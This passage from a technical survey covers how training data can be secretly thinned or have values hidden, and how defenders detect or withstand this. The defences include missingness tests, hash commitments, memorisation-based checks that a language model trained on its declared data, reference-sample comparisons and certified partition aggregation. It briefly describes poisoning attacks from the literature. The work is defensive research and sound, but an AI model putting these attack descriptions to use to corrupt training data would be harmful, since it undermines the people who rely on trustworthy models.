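| Low income | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| High income | 20 | 60 | 20 |

An attacker may have hidden the outcomes of 40 defaulters, in which case the true default rates are 60% for low-income borrowers and 40% for high-income borrowers. Or a clerk may have lost a fifth of the outcomes at random, in which case the blanks divide in the same proportions as the visible outcomes, and the true rates are 50% and 25%. Both explanations produce exactly this table, so any statistic the lender computes from the file, including a valuation score, is the same in both cases.

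The general proof splits the fitted model into two factors:

P(visible, hidden, gaps) = P(visible, gaps) × P(hidden | visible, gaps)

The analyst can test only the first factor against the data. They keep it and replace the second with a prediction of the hidden values that doesn't depend on which values are missing. For the low-income borrowers, this predicts that 20 × 40/80 = 10 of the blanks are defaults. The fit to the visible data doesn't change.

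An analyst can still test whether values are missing completely at random by checking whether records with blanks differ from the others in their visible columns. But ordinary data usually fails this test. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict which entries in 398 public census tables would be blank, using the other columns. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9 in 91% of the more than 1,100 columns with gaps. The lender's data, however, would pass even if an attacker had tampered with it, because a fifth of the outcomes are missing in each income group.

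Dropping records leaves even less evidence, because a dataset missing some records looks just like a complete dataset from a population in which such records are rarer.

Noticing missing records is a different problem when there is an outside reference. Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of Slovenians a month before their December 1990 plebiscite on independence. Staying at home would count as a no, so the survey asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know" to at least one question.

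| Treatment of the missing answers | Estimated yes share |
|---|---|
| Discard incomplete responses | 92.8% |
| Assume missing at random | 88.3% or 89.2% |
| One model of answers missing not at random | 78.2% |
| Count them all as no, or all as yes | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Result of the plebiscite | 88.5% |

The plebiscite result supported the missing-at-random estimates, which the survey data alone could not have done. But nobody had hidden answers on purpose, so the result is no reason to prefer those estimates when there may be an attacker.

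A clean validation set can serve the same purpose as the plebiscite. If the true default rate among low-income borrowers is 60%, about 60 of the 100 in the lender's trusted sample will have defaulted, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Under the innocent explanation, about 50 would have defaulted, which is only about two standard errors lower. With 400 borrowers, the difference would be about four standard errors. The sample must come from the same population as the training data, or the difference could have another cause.

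### Record counts and commitments

The simplest outside reference is a record count, which lets a defender detect that records are missing but not identify which ones. An attacker can defeat it by duplicating one record for each one removed.

A cryptographic commitment is harder to defeat. When an organisation collects data, it hashes each record, then hashes the list of hashes, and gives the final hash to someone the attacker can't influence. Dropping, adding or altering a record later changes the final hash. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) compute a similar hash from a training set. They suggest arranging the record hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until one is left, so that a developer can reveal only the records an auditor needs to see.

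The final code alone is enough to detect that records are missing. A defender who also keeps the list of hashes can locate the loss by finding the hashes that no longer match any record. If the list includes serial numbers or suppliers' names, it also shows where the missing records came from. The defender needs a backup to restore them, since nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, but can use the hashes to confirm that the backup copies are genuine.

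A commitment can only show whether records were removed after it was made. If a medical institute leaves out some patients before computing the hashes, it gets a valid commitment to an incomplete dataset. Committing earlier helps. In Koyuncu and colleagues' example, the sensor signs each field separately, which lets the data provider withhold one. If the sensor signed each complete reading together with a running number, withholding a field would invalidate the signature, and withholding a whole reading would leave a gap in the numbers. Data from the open web has no comparable point at which someone could commit to the complete set, because nobody knows how many records there should be.

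Authorised deletions also change the code, so the defender needs a log of them. The log explains why a record is missing but doesn't show whether the person who requested its deletion meant harm.

### Verifying which data trained a model

A commitment can show that the dataset was intact when training began, but not that the developer trained on all of it. Choi and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to check a developer's claim about a model's training data. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints.

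Repeating the whole training run would cost too much, so the auditor relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on records it has just trained on. For a record d and a checkpoint W, define:

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on validation records − loss on d

This should jump between two checkpoints for records that the model trained on in between. To look for skipped records:

1. The auditor measures the jumps for validation records, which the model never trained on, and finds the level that the lowest 10% fall below.
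2. They measure the jumps for a sample of the claimed training records and find what share falls below the same level.
3. They divide that share by 10%. The result is an estimated upper limit on the fraction of records that the developer skipped.

Suppose only 1% of the records the model trained on fall below the level. If the developer skipped nothing, the limit is 1/10, or 10%. If the developer skipped half the records, about 5.5% of the claimed records fall below the level, and the limit is 55%.

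Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps and skipping 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the claimed data. The test used 1% of the training data and consistently distinguished honest training from runs that skipped even a little of the data. A high limit on how much data could be missing doesn't prove that any is, so the auditor retrains the suspicious segment and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint. Without the retraining, the new checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

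The developer must also be unable to find afterwards a different dataset that matches the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues therefore use the hash of the whole dataset to set the order in which the model sees the records, so changing one bit of one record changes the order completely. A developer could still follow the correct order but skip some records, and the memorisation test is meant to detect this.

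The memorisation test can't detect records that the developer secretly added, because the auditor doesn't have them to test. Data valuation has the opposite limitation, in that it can't detect records that were removed.

The test detects when a large amount of data has been removed and shows which segment of training it was removed from. In this experiment, a segment covered about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The test doesn't reliably identify individual missing records, because some genuine training records also have small jumps. Repair is straightforward because the developer still has the data and can train on all of it.

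Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check requiring much less computation than retraining will almost certainly miss a difference of a few records. Such a check would probably miss the removal of 15 households from a study of 16,500. Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and the memorisation effect appears weaker near the end of training.

The auditor compares the model with the dataset the developer declares. If an attacker dropped records before the developer received the data, the declared and actual training sets are the same, and the model passes. The test can help verify the path from collection to the trained model if it is used with a commitment made at collection, but it cannot verify anything that happened before then.

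### Comparison with a reference sample

If records disappeared before anyone made a commitment, the defender can compare the training set with a trusted reference sample. A coverage test checks whether every kind of record in the reference sample also appears in the training set. A distribution test checks whether the proportions match, so it can also detect a group that has shrunk without disappearing.

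Suppose 5% of a population has a rare condition, and an attacker removes 100 of the 500 patients who have it from a dataset of 10,000. A coverage test finds nothing wrong, because 400 remain. If the defender knows the 5% figure exactly, they expect 495 such patients among the remaining 9,900, with a standard deviation of about 22, so a shortfall of 95 is hard to explain by chance. But if the 5% comes from a reference sample of 1,000 people, the estimate is so uncertain that the shortfall is only about 1.3 standard errors.

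Small targeted attacks are harder to detect. Barash and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack on two digits leaves 180 images of one and 200 of the other. If the defender expects equal numbers on average but doesn't know the original totals, this imbalance is ordinary, about one standard deviation from an even split. The missing images all resemble the target, so a test of the region around it would be more sensitive. But the defender doesn't know the target and would have to test many regions, some of which will look sparse by chance. LAVA's scores for validation records might help the defender choose which regions to test.

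SAVAGE, which Zhu and colleagues built to test how machine-learning pipelines cope with corrupted data, could also narrow the search. It represents corruption as a graph of which columns influence which errors, with an optional variable for whether a record stays in the dataset. In one of their examples, a computer error in a gynaecological ward excludes some female patients from a medical dataset. SAVAGE searches possible graphs, and details such as the affected group and the exclusion rate, for the corruption that most reduces a model's performance.

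In the SAVAGE experiments, patterns affecting about 5% of the data did far more damage than random errors. The patterns are readable rules about groups of records, so a defender could compare those groups with the reference sample first. Like the data-dropping robustness metric, SAVAGE measures how much harm a removal could do but doesn't detect whether one has happened.

A distribution test can detect missing records and identify the group they came from if the reference sample includes that group. It can't rule out that the two samples differ for an innocent reason. Repairing the data takes a further step, such as collecting more records from the group or giving more weight to those that remain.

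### Models of non-random missingness

After value hiding, the defender still has the incomplete records and can try to reconstruct the missing entries by modelling how values were hidden. The model has one part for the complete data and another for the chance that each value goes missing, which may depend on the value itself. Arif Khan and colleagues name not-MIWAE and GINA as machine-learning methods designed for values missing not at random.

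The visible data can't determine both parts, so the analyst has to make assumptions. The table shows how three assumptions change the estimated default rates in the lender's file with 40 blank outcomes.

| Assumption | Low-income default rate | High-income default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only defaults go missing | 60% | 40% |
| Only repayments go missing | 40% | 20% |
| The chance of going missing depends on the outcome but not on income | 50% | 25% |

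The third assumption seems reasonable, and it allows for deliberate hiding. Its only solution for this data is that every outcome had a one-in-five chance of going missing, so an analyst who used it would conclude that the gaps were innocent. That conclusion is wrong if an attacker hid the outcomes of 40 defaulters. The attacker would have hidden a third of the low-income defaults and half of the high-income ones, so the chance of going missing depended on income as well as on the outcome. The network in Koyuncu and colleagues' attack takes the whole record as input, so it can create gaps that break many simple assumptions.

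The same problem arose with the Slovenian survey. Molenberghs and colleagues found that two of their models reproduced the visible answers exactly but gave very different estimates of the hidden ones. They recommend using such models to see how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the lender assumes nothing about the gaps, it can conclude only that the default rate is between 40% and 60% for low-income borrowers in the file and between 20% and 40% for high-income borrowers.

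A model of non-random missingness can repair the data if its assumptions match the attack. A good fit doesn't show that they match, and it isn't evidence of an attack. The model does little to help locate missing values, because the blanks are already visible, but it may indicate which blanks replaced unusual values. Whole records that the attacker removed leave no blanks for the model to fill.

Arif Khan and colleagues compared 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets and found no single best method. Two of the methods were designed for non-random gaps. The gaps in the study imitated realistic behaviour, such as people withholding personal information. An attacker's gaps could be harder to fill, because the attacker can choose what to remove based on the analyst's method.

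### Certified training

Another approach is to train a model whose predictions can't change if only a few records are missing. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many submodels and taking a vote:

1. The developer uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of k partitions. The assignment depends only on that record, so removing one record doesn't move any other.
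2. They train a separate submodel on each partition.
3. For each new input, every submodel votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

Inserting or deleting a record changes only one partition, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the winner's lead by two. The prediction therefore survives any combination of insertions and deletions up to:

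⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the developer first subtracts one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose the lender trains 11 submodels, and 8 predict that an applicant will repay while 3 predict default. The lead is 5, so the certificate covers two changes. Two deletions could at worst make the vote 6 to 5, and repayment would still win, but a third could make it 5 to 6.

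The guarantee works in both directions, so using it doesn't require the original data. If the lender computes a certificate of two from data after an attacker has deleted no more than two records, the original data would have given the same prediction. The vote doesn't show whether records are missing or which ones were removed, but repairing the data is unnecessary for a certified prediction as long as the attack stays within the limit.

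Levine and Feizi's 2020 results are below. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Submodels | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
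| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

With k submodels, the certificate can't exceed k/2. Adding submodels raises this limit but leaves each with less training data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 submodels lowered their average accuracy from 56% to 35%, and the certificate fell too. Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the guarantee covers only very small removals.

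*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this weakness may be hard to avoid. It conjectures that the number of poisoned records any learner can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of records needed to learn the task. If this is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and difficult tasks, which need many records, would be fragile under any method.

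The certificate also covers value hiding, but altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The developer must fill gaps separately within each partition, because if they used the mean of the whole dataset, hiding one value would affect every submodel and the guarantee would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi corrected a similar problem in an existing image model, which scaled its inputs using constants computed from the full training set. However, the attacks by Koyuncu and colleagues hid at least 4.5% of a column's entries, and every certificate in the table covers a much smaller share of the records.

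In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend partitioning to language models and include deletions in their definition of an attack. They split 50,000 examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a small language model on each to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes, 0.5% of the data, to make the system produce a different valid tool call. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning, so a certifiably stable response can still be wrong. Running all 500 models in sequence on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

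This guarantee covers deletions only if removing one example leaves the others in their partitions. Levine and Feizi's hash ensures this, but it doesn't generally produce partitions of equal size. Ghitu and Wicker use partitions of 100 examples, which suggests that they assign examples differently. If their method depends on an example's position in the dataset, one deletion could change many partitions.

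Most other recent certificates concern different attacks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives stronger guarantees with fewer partitions, but only against changed labels. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate the worst possible attack exactly for small models. Their attacker can alter records or replace them one for one, but can't delete them without replacing them.

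Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the data with added noise. They describe limits on corrupted examples and on changes to features, labels and test inputs, but do not list deletion separately. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks of linked records. When an attacker could poison both labels and links, the method achieved almost no usable certified accuracy against even one change.

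*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) may be more relevant to deletion because it covers machine unlearning as well as poisoning. Its method bounds how far changes to the data could move a model's parameters during training, so the developer can train one ordinary model instead of hundreds. Sosnin and colleagues, who developed the method, say these bounds can be too loose to guarantee anything useful.
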